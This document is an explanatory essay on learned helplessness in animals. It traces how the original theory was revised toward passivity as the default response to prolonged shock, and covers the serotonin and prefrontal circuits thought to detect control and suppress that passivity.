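# Controllability detection and the revised neuroscience of learned helplessness

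## What is learned helplessness, and how was it first explained?

Learned helplessness is an animal's failure to escape a harm that it could easily escape, after an earlier harm that it could not control. Psychologists first studied it in dogs. A dog hangs in a harness and receives several dozen electric shocks that it cannot stop. The next day it is put in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier, and it can turn off the shock by jumping the barrier. A dog that has not been through the harness shocks runs about, scrambles over the barrier by accident, and within a few trials jumps promptly. The dog from the harness also runs about at first, but then it lies down, whines and takes the shock. On later trials it mostly stops trying to escape.

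The original explanation was that the dog had learned that nothing it did mattered. Seligman and Maier, who proposed that explanation, now defend nearly the reverse with Baratta in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023). They argue that prolonged aversive events produce passivity by themselves, and that an animal can learn that it has control, which suppresses the passivity. The revision matters to anyone deciding which human drives to give a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that uses learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. If particular circuits detect control and suppress passivity, a designer might be able to keep, alter or omit them, but if the sense of control results from general learning, there may be no separate mechanism to remove.

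### An accident in Solomon's laboratory

In the mid-1960s, Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania was studying how animals learn to avoid shock. An animal that jumps when a warning light comes on receives no shock, so it is unclear what rewards the jump. Solomon proposed that the animal comes to fear the light because it has been paired with shock, and that relief from this fear is the reward. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000) describe in *From Helplessness to Hope* how two graduate students, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, tried to test this idea. They taught dogs to fear a signal, then tried to teach them to avoid shock in a different apparatus. Many of the dogs did not even learn to escape the shock once it had started. Leaf and Overmier reversed the order of the two steps and continued their test, but Martin Seligman, from the same laboratory, and Steven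 Maier, from the one next door, thought this failure to learn might be more interesting than Solomon's theory.

In Pavlovian conditioning with shock, a signal precedes a shock that the animal cannot influence. Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, omitted the signal. They gave three groups of eight dogs inescapable shock on different schedules, left a fourth group unshocked, and tested every dog a day later on ten trials in the shuttle box. The unshocked dogs failed to escape on 16 of their 80 trials. Dogs that had received 64 shocks of five seconds each failed on 68, and the other two shocked groups failed on 55 and 42.

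Overmier and Seligman tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the dogs may have grown used to shock, in which case a stronger current should have made them respond. But when the shuttle-box current was raised from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamperes, another eight dogs still failed on 54 of 80 trials. The second was that the dogs might have learned a posture in the harness that eased the shock and later interfered with jumping. To test this, Overmier and Seligman paralysed some dogs with curare during the harness shocks so that they could not move. These dogs failed on 47 trials, compared with 13 for dogs given curare without the shocks. Overmier and Seligman ended the paper by suggesting that the dogs had learned "helplessness" and that the next experiments should vary how much control a dog had.

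### The three-group experiment

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, made that comparison with 24 dogs in three groups of eight. Dogs in the escape group received 64 shocks in the harness and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the yoked group received the same number and length of shocks, but their panels did nothing, and they typically stopped pressing them after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks. Twenty-four hours later, all the dogs had ten trials in the shuttle box.

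| Group | Mean failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed on 9 or 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked, inescapable shock | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Dogs that had controlled the shock did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked. Both shocked groups had each received about 226 seconds of shock in total, so shock alone could not explain the failures. In another experiment, an earlier session of escapable shock protected dogs against the effects of later inescapable shock, which Seligman and Maier came to call immunization.

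Later descriptions usually pair each yoked animal with a single partner, and rat laboratories came to run the experiment that way. One rat turns a wheel to end a shock to its tail, and a second rat's shock ends at the same instant. In 1967, the yoked dogs instead received, on each trial, a shock as long as the escape group's average for that trial.

### Contingency

Learning theorists of the day explained learning by contiguity, the close succession of an action and an outcome. Pressing grows stronger if relief follows and weaker if nothing does. Maier and colleagues later called these pairings "magic moments". If the yoked dogs registered only such moments, they had no way to learn that they lacked control.

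Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave the formal alternative. An animal has control over an outcome if the probability of the outcome given some action differs from its probability without that action. The difference is the contingency:

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a shock stops within a few seconds 90 percent of the time when a dog presses a panel and 10 percent of the time when it does not. The contingency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the dog has a good deal of control. If the shock instead stops half the time whether or not the dog presses, the contingency is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and pressing is useless.

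An animal that tracked contiguity alone would have reason to keep pressing in the useless case, because half of its presses bring relief, which looks like an ordinary schedule of intermittent reward. To learn that pressing has no effect, it must also track what happens when it does not press. A negative contingency also gives an animal control. If shock stops whenever the dog keeps still and never when it moves, the contingency of moving is −1, and the dog can get relief every time by keeping still. An outcome is uncontrollable only when the contingency is zero for everything the animal can do.

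### The original theory

In Maier and Seligman's theory, a dog shocked in a harness struggles, turns its head and barks, but finds that relief comes just as often without each of these actions. The dog learns that the end of shock does not depend on what it does, and it expects the same in future. This expectation carries over to the shuttle box because shock occurs there too. Animals try to escape partly because they expect trying to work, so the dog tries less. If it does jump and the shock stops, its earlier learning interferes with learning that jumping works, because it has often seen shock stop by coincidence after it acted.

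The theory distinguishes actual control from perceived control, the animal's own estimate, and holds that the estimate is what causes helplessness. Maier and Seligman pointed to experiments by David Glass and Jerome Singer in which students worked while exposed to loud noise. Students who had a button they believed would stop the noise, but never pressed it, did as well as students who could actually turn the noise off.

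Good evidence suggested that inescapable shock impaired learning as well as effort. About a third of the dogs with a history of inescapable shock would sit through a few trials, jump successfully once, and then go back to taking the shock, which naive dogs rarely did after a successful jump. Experiments with rats tested this more exactly. After inescapable shock, rats learned normally to escape by crossing a shuttle box once, but many failed when escape took two crossings. Maier and Testa kept the two crossings but interrupted the shock for one second after the first, which made the link between crossing and relief easier to notice without making the task less tiring. The previously shocked rats then learned as well as rats without that history. In the converse experiment, one crossing was enough but the shock stopped a second late. This delay badly slowed the previously shocked rats but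 did not affect the others. Tired or sluggish muscles would not produce that pattern. In later work that Maier and colleagues describe, animals had to withhold a movement to escape, and those with a history of uncontrollable shock failed by moving too much.

The theory also suggested a cure. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) used leashes to drag dogs across the shuttle box, repeatedly forcing them to make the response that ended the shock. Three persistently helpless dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 pulls before they began to cross by themselves, and their recovery lasted. The revised theory can also explain this recovery, because dragging a dog to safety would teach it that it has control.

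### What the theory explained badly

Overmier and Seligman had already found that the effect faded within two days. Dogs tested 24 hours after inescapable shock failed on 57 of 80 trials, while separate groups tested at 48, 72 and 144 hours failed on 18, 23 and 19, about as often as dogs that had never been shocked. If an expectation had caused the failures, it should have lasted, because nothing had happened in the meantime to correct it.

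Findings differ on how long helplessness lasts. Seligman and Maier retested their six most helpless dogs after a week, and five of them failed on every trial. But those dogs had already received a session of shock in the shuttle box at 24 hours, and the box itself may have become a trigger for helplessness. In 1976 Maier and Seligman reported that rats still failed after 168 hours, and they treated the fading of helplessness in dogs as a special case. Baratta and colleagues now give two to three days as the general duration and consider it a problem for the theory. If the early rat results were typical, the problem is smaller than they suggest.

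The breadth of the effects is harder to explain away. After inescapable shock, but not after equal escapable shock, rats fight less, eat and drink less, sleep badly, avoid other rats, acquire new fears more strongly and lose them more slowly. A belief that trying is useless could explain why a rat does not press a lever, but not why it becomes more frightened of a tone. Some effects are the same with or without control, so inescapable shock is not simply a larger dose of stress. Baratta and colleagues list a reduced preference for sugar water, less wheel running and the release of stress hormones among these. Control changes only some of the effects of shock, which suggests that it acts on particular circuits.

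The most serious problem is that the three-group design cannot distinguish between two explanations. The yoked animals do badly, while the escape group and the unshocked group do well. This could mean that shock alone does not affect later escape, and that learning about the lack of control does the damage. It could also mean that shock does the damage, and that learning about control prevents it. Both explanations predict the same results, so repeating the experiment could not decide between them. It did not occur to Maier and Seligman that the escape dogs had learned the important thing. They looked for the cause in the yoked group because it differed from normal animals, which was reasonable when almost nobody had measured how stress affects behaviour. Baratta and colleagues count only 158 papers under "psychological stress" in the PubMed database for 1967, most of them about matters such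 as blood pressure and hormones.

### Church's objection

Another objection is that the groups may not have received equal treatment. Russell Church argued in 1964 that a yoked comparison can turn random differences between individuals into a systematic difference between groups. Suppose half the animals are sensitive to shock and half are not. A sensitive animal with a working panel presses quickly and gets short shocks, while an insensitive one presses more slowly and gets longer shocks. In a quarter of the pairs, a sensitive yoked animal will have an insensitive partner and so receive long shocks. No sensitive animal in the escape group receives long shocks. If sensitive animals that receive long shocks are the ones that later fail, the yoked group will do worse even though no animal has learned anything about control. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because it comes from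 the pairing.

In another version of Church's argument, a single animal's sensitivity to shock varies from moment to moment. An animal with control, unlike a yoked one, can cut a shock short just when it hurts most.

Maier and Seligman dismissed the objection in a footnote, arguing that the yoked group in their work was the experimental group and the others were the controls. This reply is weak, because renaming the groups does not change which animals took long shocks while they were sensitive to them. The averaging in the 1967 experiment is a better defence, because it meant that no yoked dog could be paired with an unusually slow partner. But a sensitive yoked dog would still have taken longer shocks than a sensitive dog that could press the panel. Seligman and Maier also dropped two dogs from the escape group for failing to learn to use the panel. One of them escaped normally when tested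 48 hours later, but most helpless dogs have recovered by then.

Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, directly tested the version of Church's argument about lasting individual differences, using two yoked chicks for every chick that could end the shock. The yoked chicks later failed on 53 percent of trials, against 21 percent for those with control and 3 percent for the unshocked. Job reasoned that if the pattern of shock caused the failures, two chicks that shared a partner should perform similarly, but he found no correlation between them. This is weak evidence, because Church's simple assumptions predict a correlation of only about one third, given that the two chicks may differ in their own sensitivity, and nine pairs are far too few to detect it. Job's other result is stronger evidence against the argument. Of the 18 yoked chicks, 16 showed the effect, whereas Church's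 argument predicts about a quarter and a more generous version predicts half.

In later experiments on learning in the rat's spinal cord, described in the review *Metaplasticity and behavior*, researchers adjusted the test shock until every rat flexed its leg equally strongly, and the previously yoked rats still failed to learn. This rules out a difference in responsiveness at the time of testing, but not unequal exposure during the earlier training. Job did not test the moment-to-moment version of the objection. So the objection does not explain effects as large as those in the dogs and the chicks, but it is a reason to be wary of small differences between a yoked group and its partners.

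### The brain regions involved

Several brain regions recur in research on control. The dorsal raphe nucleus is a cluster of neurons in the brainstem, about 30,000 in the rat, that supplies much of the forebrain's serotonin. Nearly all of its direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies near the midline at the front of the brain and, in the rat, includes the prelimbic cortex. The amygdala is important for fear, the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain for fight and flight, and the dorsal striatum for learning which actions work. The locus coeruleus, another brainstem cluster, releases noradrenaline. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* summarises a model in which the locus coeruleus sends signals to the dorsal raphe nucleus, which then acts on the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray.

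## Why is passivity now thought to be the default?

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) withdrew the central claim of the theory they had set out forty years earlier. They argue that passivity and heightened fear are the unlearned response to prolonged aversive stimulation. An animal can become passive without noticing that it lacks control, and noticing would not be enough to make it passive. But it can learn that it does have control, and this learning prevents the response.

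Thomas Minor, Nancy Dess and Bruce Overmier had already reversed the theory in 1991, arguing that stressors do harm by themselves and that control blocks the harm. Overmier was one of the two students whose experiments on dogs had started the research. Behavioural experiments could not decide between the two theories, and the original one stayed dominant. But the theories imply different things about the brain. Under the original theory, the lack of control should switch something on in the yoked animal, whereas under the revised theory, shock should switch it on in both animals and control should switch it off in the animal that has control.

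### What "default" does not mean

Animals respond actively when they are first shocked, so calling passivity the "default" does not mean that they are passive until something rouses them. Dogs that have not been shocked before struggle and flee, and rats that have not been shocked before escape with very short delays by the second or third trial. Passivity follows only long exposure, about 100 shocks in the later experiments with rats, and even then it takes time to appear. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning* describes rats that enter the escape test agitated and fearful after inescapable shock, and become unresponsive as the test goes on.

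Many animals never become passive. Maier and Seligman put the share of helpless animals in the early experiments at about two thirds, but *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD and Their Correlates* cites work in which only 22 percent of mice became helpless. Such figures depend on the species, the shocks and how the researcher defines helplessness. Still, if most mice in a study don't become passive, passivity is a default only in the sense that a particular brain system produces it when nothing restrains that system. Defenders of the revised theory can suppose that something other than control restrains it in the resilient mice, but they would have to identify what does, because otherwise the theory would fit any result.

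The unshocked group's behavior also needs explaining, because these animals receive shocks in the shuttle box but do not become passive during the test. Maier and Seligman answer that serotonin, which they hold responsible for the passivity, builds up over several trials. A rat that learns to escape within two or three trials has gained control before there is enough serotonin to stop it.

They explain in the same way why the dogs that had controlled shock in 1967 did no better than the unshocked dogs, although the revised theory implies that control should have prepared them better. The shuttle box is so easy that there was little room for improvement. In a 1983 experiment by Joseph Volpicelli and colleagues, rats that had earlier controlled shock did learn to escape better than unshocked rats, and they kept running longer when escape was impossible.

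### The evidence from the dorsal raphe nucleus

Maier's laboratory worked backwards from the behaviour to find the brain system. Most effects that depend on control are either a weaker tendency to fight or flee, or a stronger tendency to fear. Serotonin from the dorsal raphe nucleus inhibits the upper part of the periaqueductal gray and strengthens the response of the amygdala and a neighbouring region, so a surge of activity in the nucleus would produce both changes.

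Only about a third of the neurons in the rat's dorsal raphe nucleus make serotonin, so activity in the nucleus as a whole would be weak evidence that those neurons were active. The researchers therefore labelled the serotonin neurons and checked them for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. Inescapable shock produced far more Fos in these neurons than escapable shock did.

Microdialysis tracks serotonin over time by sampling the fluid between brain cells through a fine probe while the animal is awake and moving. When the shocks began, serotonin in the nucleus rose fast and steeply in both groups. It fell sharply in the rats with a working wheel once they had learned to turn it, even though the shocks continued, but stayed high in the yoked rats.

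The timing of the serotonin rise is some of the best evidence for the revision. Serotonin rose at once in both groups, and later changed only in the rats that had gained control. If the neurons responded to a learned lack of control, serotonin should have climbed gradually in the yoked rats as they discovered that nothing worked. Baratta and colleagues leave out the early rise when they summarize serotonin as increasing under inescapable but not escapable shock.

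Other experiments interfered with the system directly.

| What the researchers did | When | Behaviour in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the dorsal raphe nucleus | Before inescapable shock | Normal |
| Inhibited its serotonin neurons with a drug | During inescapable shock | Normal |
| Inhibited the same neurons | During the later test | Normal |
| Blocked one type of serotonin receptor (5-HT2C) in regions the nucleus supplies | During the later test | Normal |
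| Excited the nucleus with a drug | Without any shock | Passive and fearful |

The first four results show that passivity requires raphe activity during both the shock and the test. They are consistent with both theories, because an expectation that nothing works would also need some route to affect behaviour, and the raphe nucleus could be that route.

The last result is stronger evidence against the original theory. Rats that received no shock could not have learned that it was uncontrollable, so an animal can become passive without such learning. The result does not show how passivity arises when there is shock. It also does not isolate the role of the serotonin cells, because one of the drugs, picrotoxin, blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA and so would have released other cells in the nucleus from inhibition too.

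### Why the effects last for days and take so many forms

Serotonin in regions such as the amygdala does not stay high until the next day's test, so the passivity needs another explanation. The lasting change is in how strongly the raphe neurons react.

Raphe neurons release serotonin onto one another as well as into distant regions. Their cell bodies carry 5-HT1A autoreceptors, which are receptors for the neurons' own transmitter. When serotonin binds to them, the neuron fires less. During inescapable shock, serotonin in the raphe nucleus stays high for so long that the autoreceptors become less sensitive. For some days afterward, they inhibit firing only weakly, so even a mild disturbance makes the neurons release too much serotonin.

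The laboratory showed this by putting a juvenile rat in an adult's cage for a few minutes. The visit did not raise serotonin in the amygdala of unshocked adults or of adults that had controlled their shocks. Adults that had received inescapable shock had a sharp rise in serotonin there and investigated the juvenile less than normal rats do.

The autoreceptors recover within three days, which is about when the passivity and fear disappear. The timing could be a coincidence, but a more direct test also supports the link. Researchers injected the nucleus with a drug that kept serotonin off the autoreceptors during inescapable shock, and the rats later behaved as if they had never been shocked. The revised theory attributes helplessness to a temporary physical change, so it can explain why helplessness fades, which the original theory could not.

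Autoreceptors may not be the only cause. In *Two models of inescapable stress increase tph2 mRNA expression*, Donner, Kubala and colleagues (2018) measured the activity of tph2, the gene for an enzyme that sets the pace of serotonin production. Inescapable shock increased the gene's activity in one part of the dorsal raphe nucleus 4 and 28 hours later. Neurons with more of the enzyme could make more serotonin. But the experiment had no group with escapable shock, so it cannot show whether control would have prevented the change.

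A harder problem is that some animals stay helpless for longer. The review *Encore* gives two to three days for mice but up to a week for rats, in line with the early rat results. Some of the long-lasting cases may be ordinary fear of a place. In an experiment Maier and Seligman describe, a procedure that weakens conditioned fear improved later escape in rats that had been shocked inside the shuttle box, but not in rats shocked elsewhere. Rats that freeze in a box where they were shocked can look helpless for as long as they remember the box. Neither this fear nor the autoreceptors would explain a week of helplessness in animals tested somewhere new.

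The raphe neurons affect behavior in several ways because they reach many brain regions. Serotonin suppresses flight in the periaqueductal gray and strengthens fear in the amygdala, which is why a shocked rat can be both slow to escape and quick to fear a tone. The neurons also release serotonin in the dorsal striatum, where an excess could make it hard for previously shocked rats to learn which action brings relief, even if they do not believe that actions are useless.

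### What control leaves unchanged

Control does not reduce every effect of shock, as it would if it simply made shock less stressful. The clearest case in rats is the hormonal response to stress, in which the hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which then signals the adrenal glands. Maier and Seligman report that escapable and inescapable shock produce equally large responses at all three stages, and that the pituitary and adrenal hormone responses also last equally long. Baratta and colleagues add that control makes no difference to many immune responses or to the responses of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart and other organs. Both kinds of shock also reduce wheel running and make rats react more strongly to innate threats, such as a predator's smell.

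These results also bear on Russell Church's objection that the yoked animals may in effect receive a harsher shock than their partners. A harsher shock should produce a larger hormonal response, but the yoked animals' response was no larger. This comparison would mean little if a hundred shocks raise the hormones to their maximum, but that is less of a concern because the response also lasted equally long in both groups.

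Two of the usual examples are weaker. The first is the loss of preference for sugar water. In 2016 Maier and Seligman listed it among the effects that control prevents, but in 2023 Baratta and colleagues, including Maier and Seligman, listed it among those that control does not prevent. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether inescapable shock reduces the preference at all. The second is the hormonal response, which Maier and Seligman say differed between rats and dogs, so an equal response in rats is not a general rule for mammals.

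Maier and Seligman explain the equal hormonal response by anatomy. They argue that the dorsal raphe nucleus sends few or no fibres to the paraventricular nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that starts the response, so inhibiting the dorsal raphe would not reduce the response. However, Nakamura (2013), in *The role of the dorsal raphé nucleus in reward-seeking behavior*, cites evidence that single raphe neurons send branches to both the paraventricular nucleus and the amygdala. If such branches are common, the anatomical explanation needs revising, but the finding that control prevents some effects of shock and not others would still hold.

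### Does control add inhibition, or does its absence add excitation?

The serotonin neurons are more active under inescapable shock than under escapable shock. Either they receive more excitation when control is absent, as the original theory would suggest, or they receive more inhibition when control is present. The nucleus probably doesn't detect control on its own. It would have to compute whether the end of the shock depends on turning the wheel, and Maier and Seligman point out that it lacks the necessary input about movement and bodily sensation.

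Researchers have measured several signals that excite the nucleus and found them equally strong in both conditions. The most detailed evidence concerns the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain that responds to punishment and to missing rewards. In *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical for the Behavioral and Neurochemical*, Dolzani, Baratta and colleagues (2016) gave rats a gene that lets green light silence habenula neurons. They then gave the rats 100 inescapable five-second shocks, with the light on only during the shocks.

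A day later, the team measured how much each rat investigated a juvenile, as a percentage of its level before the shocks. Among rats that received the light but lacked the silencing gene, shock reduced investigation by about 45 percentage points. Among rats with silenced neurons, the reduction was about 6 points, small enough to be chance. Silencing also prevented serotonin from rising in the amygdala during the shocks and, to the team's surprise, during the next day's encounter with the juvenile. The autoreceptors may have kept their sensitivity because there was no flood of serotonin on the first day, which would explain the second result.

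The team then tested whether this input depends on control. They labelled the habenula neurons that connect to the raphe nucleus and counted how many contained Fos. Compared with unshocked rats, the share in the medial part of the lateral habenula was about 15 percentage points higher after escapable shock and about 12 points higher after inescapable shock. Given the uncertainty in these results, inescapable shock could have had the greater effect, but by at most about 4 points. A large difference in excitation from this source is therefore unlikely, though Fos counts show how many neurons were active and give little information about how fast or how long they fired.

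Nakamura cites many studies in which stimulating the habenula suppressed the serotonin neurons through an inhibitory relay. But Dolzani and colleagues found that silencing the habenula lowered serotonin, which implies that its net effect during shock is to excite those neurons. Both could be true if the habenula's direct route to the neurons and its indirect route through the relay dominate under different conditions.

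If the dorsal raphe nucleus receives equal excitation whether or not an animal can control a stressor, but is less active when the animal has control, the difference must come from inhibition. This reasoning holds for the inputs researchers have measured, but the nucleus receives many others, so researchers also need direct evidence of an inhibitory signal that appears when an animal has control. Maier's group traced such a signal to the prefrontal cortex.

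The raphe experiments show that rats can become passive without learning that their actions are useless. Maier and Seligman also make the broader and much less well-supported claim that nothing in the brain switches on specifically because control is absent. Tests of a few inputs to one nucleus cannot establish that claim, because a rat might well learn that its actions are useless and store this knowledge outside the circuit that makes it passive.

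### The case for noradrenaline

Jay Weiss, who was studying control over shock at about the same time as Seligman and Maier, emphasised a different transmitter, noradrenaline. He found that inescapable shock depletes it in the locus coeruleus. Noradrenaline normally inhibits the neurons there that release it, so they become overactive when it runs low. Weiss considered this overactivity essential to the passivity, which he called behavioural depression. The mechanism resembles the one later found in the raphe nucleus, where a transmitter also stops inhibiting the neurons that release it.

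Maier and Seligman object that nobody could say how overactivity in the locus coeruleus would make an animal passive or afraid. They accept that noradrenaline is necessary, because blocking its receptors in the dorsal raphe nucleus during inescapable shock let rats escape normally later. But escapable and inescapable shock activated the locus coeruleus equally, so Maier and Seligman treat it as one of the sources that excite the raphe nucleus whether or not the animal has control.

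This is a reasonable way to combine the two accounts, but it does not settle every question in favour of serotonin. Interrupting the chain at the habenula, at the noradrenaline receptors or in the raphe nucleus prevents the later deficits, so being necessary does not set the raphe nucleus apart. The reasons to treat it as central are that the two conditions differ there, although its known inputs do not, and that its outputs reach the regions responsible for flight and fear. Equal activity in the locus coeruleus during shock also does not rule out unequal depletion of noradrenaline, the change that Weiss stressed.

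### What else the raphe nucleus does

The dorsal raphe nucleus does more than produce passivity. Nakamura recorded from single neurons there while monkeys moved their eyes to obtain larger or smaller rewards. Some neurons fired more when the monkey expected or received a large reward, others when the reward was small, and these differences lasted throughout a trial. Animals will also press a bar repeatedly to receive electrical stimulation in or near the raphe nuclei, which suggests that activity there does not always discourage action. Drug experiments have given conflicting results, though Nakamura concludes that most of them show serotonin restraining the pursuit of reward.

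Part of the explanation may be that the nucleus contains several kinds of neuron. Recordings from it may include cells that make no serotonin, and the serotonin cells differ from one another. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, review evidence that separate groups of raphe neurons, with different connections, regulate emotion, motivation and responses to stress. They reject the idea that serotonin raises or lowers mood uniformly across the brain. That also makes it less strange that excess serotonin makes rats passive when many antidepressants work by increasing it.

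The experiments on control mainly involve serotonin neurons in the middle and rear of the dorsal raphe nucleus, while shocks activate them strongly for an hour or more. Drugs and lesions affect many neighbouring cells at once, so these experiments do not show whether the neurons that produce passivity are also involved in reward at other times.

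## How does the prefrontal cortex detect control and suppress passivity?

To detect control, a rat has to compare how often shock stops after it turns the wheel with how often shock stops otherwise. Baratta and colleagues propose that a loop of brain regions including the prelimbic cortex makes this comparison, and that other prelimbic cells use the result to quiet the serotonin neurons of the dorsal raphe nucleus. There is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex can quiet those neurons, but less evidence that the loop makes the comparison, and much of that comes from rats working for food.

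### From the wheel to the raphe nucleus

The raphe nucleus lacks the input needed for this comparison, so the detector is probably elsewhere. Baratta and colleagues also doubted that such a small nucleus could contain the circuitry, but this argument is weaker because the comparison involves only two probabilities. They looked for the detector in the medial prefrontal cortex because contingency learning depends largely on the cortex, and this region is the nucleus's main source of direct cortical input.

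The route they propose has five steps:

1. The rat turns the wheel and the shock ends. Over repeated shocks, the prelimbic cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the dorsal striatum, register that the end of the shock depends on the turn.
2. The loop returns to the prelimbic cortex through the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain whose fibres excite prelimbic cells.
3. This input activates a separate set of prelimbic cells, whose fibres run down to the dorsal raphe nucleus.
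4. There they release glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, mainly onto inhibitory GABA neurons.
5. The GABA neurons inhibit the serotonin neurons beside them. Less serotonin reaches the amygdala, the periaqueductal gray and the striatum, so the rat does not become passive.

The fourth step explains how an excitatory pathway can have an inhibitory effect, and it has direct anatomical support. The review *Neuroanatomical Substrates of Rodent Social Behavior* cites electron microscopy showing that prefrontal fibres in the raphe nucleus connect preferentially with GABA neurons. Challis, Beck and Berton (2014), in *Optogenetic modulation of descending prefrontocortical inputs to the dorsal raphe*, tested the connection in mice by activating the prefrontal fibres with light. This excited GABA neurons, but they detected no such response in serotonin neurons.

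### Two systems for learning an action

The first two steps come from research on how rats learn to work for food. A rat can learn to press a lever through two systems. Through the goal-directed system, it learns that pressing produces food. Through the habit system, it learns to press when certain cues are present, and the food is not part of what it has learned.

Researchers distinguish the two systems by changing the outcome after training. If food starts to arrive just as often without pressing, or if the rat no longer values the food, a rat using the goal-directed system presses less, while one using the habit system keeps pressing. Only the goal-directed system tracks the contingency between pressing and food, so it is the natural candidate for detecting control.

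Goal-directed learning depends on the prelimbic cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and the mediodorsal thalamus, while habits depend on the sensorimotor cortex and the dorsolateral (outer) striatum. Only the goal-directed system needs attention and working memory. Animals usually start with the goal-directed system and shift to habit as an action becomes routine, but the shift can come early, and recent stress makes it more likely.

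A rat can learn to turn a wheel promptly without using the circuit that tracks contingency. Baratta and colleagues argue that control protects a rat only if it learns to turn the wheel through the goal-directed system. Nearly all the experiments behind this claim used males, and females seem to rely more on habit in this task.

### The raphe-projecting cells respond to control

In 2009 Baratta's team tested whether control activates the prefrontal cells that project to the raphe nucleus. They injected a fluorescent tracer into the middle and rear of the nucleus, where nerve endings took it up and carried it back to their cell bodies. This labelled the prefrontal cells that project there. The rats later received escapable shock, yoked inescapable shock or no shock, and the team checked the labelled cells for Fos, the marker of recent activity.

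Escapable shock activated more of the labelled cells than inescapable shock did, specifically in the prelimbic cortex. The inputs known to excite the raphe nucleus do not show this difference. But Fos shows only that the cells were active, not what activated them or whether their activity mattered.

### Silencing and activating the prefrontal cortex

In *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior* (2005), Amat, Baratta and colleagues had already tested whether prefrontal activity matters. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into rats' medial prefrontal cortex before escapable or yoked inescapable shock. Other rats received the drug but no shock.

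With the prefrontal cortex silenced, rats that could end the shock had as much raphe activity as rats that could not. The rats with control later failed to escape in the shuttle box and froze more after shock, as yoked rats do. Control did not protect them, even though they had learned to turn the wheel to end the shock as fast as rats with a working prefrontal cortex.

Silencing the cortex had no effect on unshocked rats, so the drug does not make rats passive by itself. It also had no effect on yoked rats, which suggests that silencing does not simply make shock more harmful, although these rats may already have been too badly affected for further harm to show.

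In 2008 the laboratory did the reverse and used a drug to activate the medial prefrontal cortex during shock. Yoked rats given an inactive injection had a strong raphe response and later escaped poorly, as usual. Yoked rats given the drug had a much weaker raphe response and later escaped well, although nothing they did had affected the shock.

Together, the two experiments separate actual control from prefrontal activity:

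| | Shock the rat could end | Shock the rat could not end |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefrontal cortex active** | Protected (no drug needed) | Protected (drug activated the cortex) |
| **Prefrontal cortex silenced or not engaged** | Not protected (drug silenced the cortex) | Not protected (with or without silencing) |

Protection from passivity depends on whether the prefrontal cortex is active during the shock. Control normally produces this activity, but control does not protect a rat whose prefrontal cortex stays inactive, and prefrontal activity protects even a rat that has no control.

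These experiments also avoid Russell Church's objection to yoked comparisons. The most informative comparison in 2005 was between two groups that could end their own shocks, and in 2008 it was between two groups that could not. Differences in sensitivity to shock would affect both groups in each comparison alike.

The drugs acted on a region that sends fibres to many places, including the amygdala, and not only on the prelimbic cells that project to the raphe nucleus. The infralimbic cortex, which lies just below the prelimbic cortex, reduces fear through its connections with the amygdala. Baratta and colleagues report that silencing it removes the protection against fear that control normally gives. So control can probably act through at least two outputs of the prefrontal cortex, one limiting passivity and the other limiting fear.

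### Does the cortex detect control or pass on the result?

In a 2005 press release from the US National Institute of Mental Health, Maier said that the cortex detects control and then sends inhibitory signals to the brainstem. The 2005 experiment supports the claim about inhibitory signals, but it doesn't show that the cortex detects control. Silencing the cortex might have stopped the rats from detecting control, or it might have stopped a signal about control, computed elsewhere, from reaching the raphe nucleus. In either case, the rats would turn the wheel but get no protection.

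The 2008 experiment has the same ambiguity. The drug may have led yoked rats to overestimate their control, or it may have quieted the raphe nucleus while their estimate stayed at zero. The table therefore separates protection from actual control but provides little evidence about perceived control, because neither experiment measured it. Disconnecting the wheel would give some indication of it. A rat that had been tracking whether its turns ended the shock should soon turn the wheel less, while a rat turning out of habit should continue for longer.

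Experiments on the striatum give better evidence about detection. In 2014 Amat and colleagues found that escapable shock produced more Fos than inescapable shock in the dorsomedial striatum, part of the goal-directed system, but not in the dorsolateral striatum, part of the habit system. They then blocked NMDA receptors, glutamate receptors that many kinds of learning require, in one region or the other while rats received escapable shock.

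| Where the drug blocked NMDA receptors | Turning the wheel | Raphe serotonin during shock | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsomedial striatum | Normal | High, as if the rat had no control | Lost |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Normal | Low, as usual with control | Kept |

This is the strongest evidence that protection depends on how a rat learns to end the shock, because both groups ended their shocks equally well but only interference with the goal-directed system removed the protection. The drug probably disrupted a step before the proposed output from the prefrontal cortex to the raphe nucleus, since the dorsomedial striatum is not part of that output.

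The result still does not show that the dorsomedial striatum or the prelimbic cortex computes a contingency for shock, an inference that relies on the experiments with food. *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase in the prefrontal cortex* suggests that escapable shock may activate the prelimbic cortex because it normally engages learning about actions and their outcomes. But it also cites evidence that fear learning raises prelimbic activity of ERK, an enzyme involved in lasting changes to neurons. A rat can learn to fear a tone without controlling anything, so prelimbic activity alone does not show that the rat has detected control.

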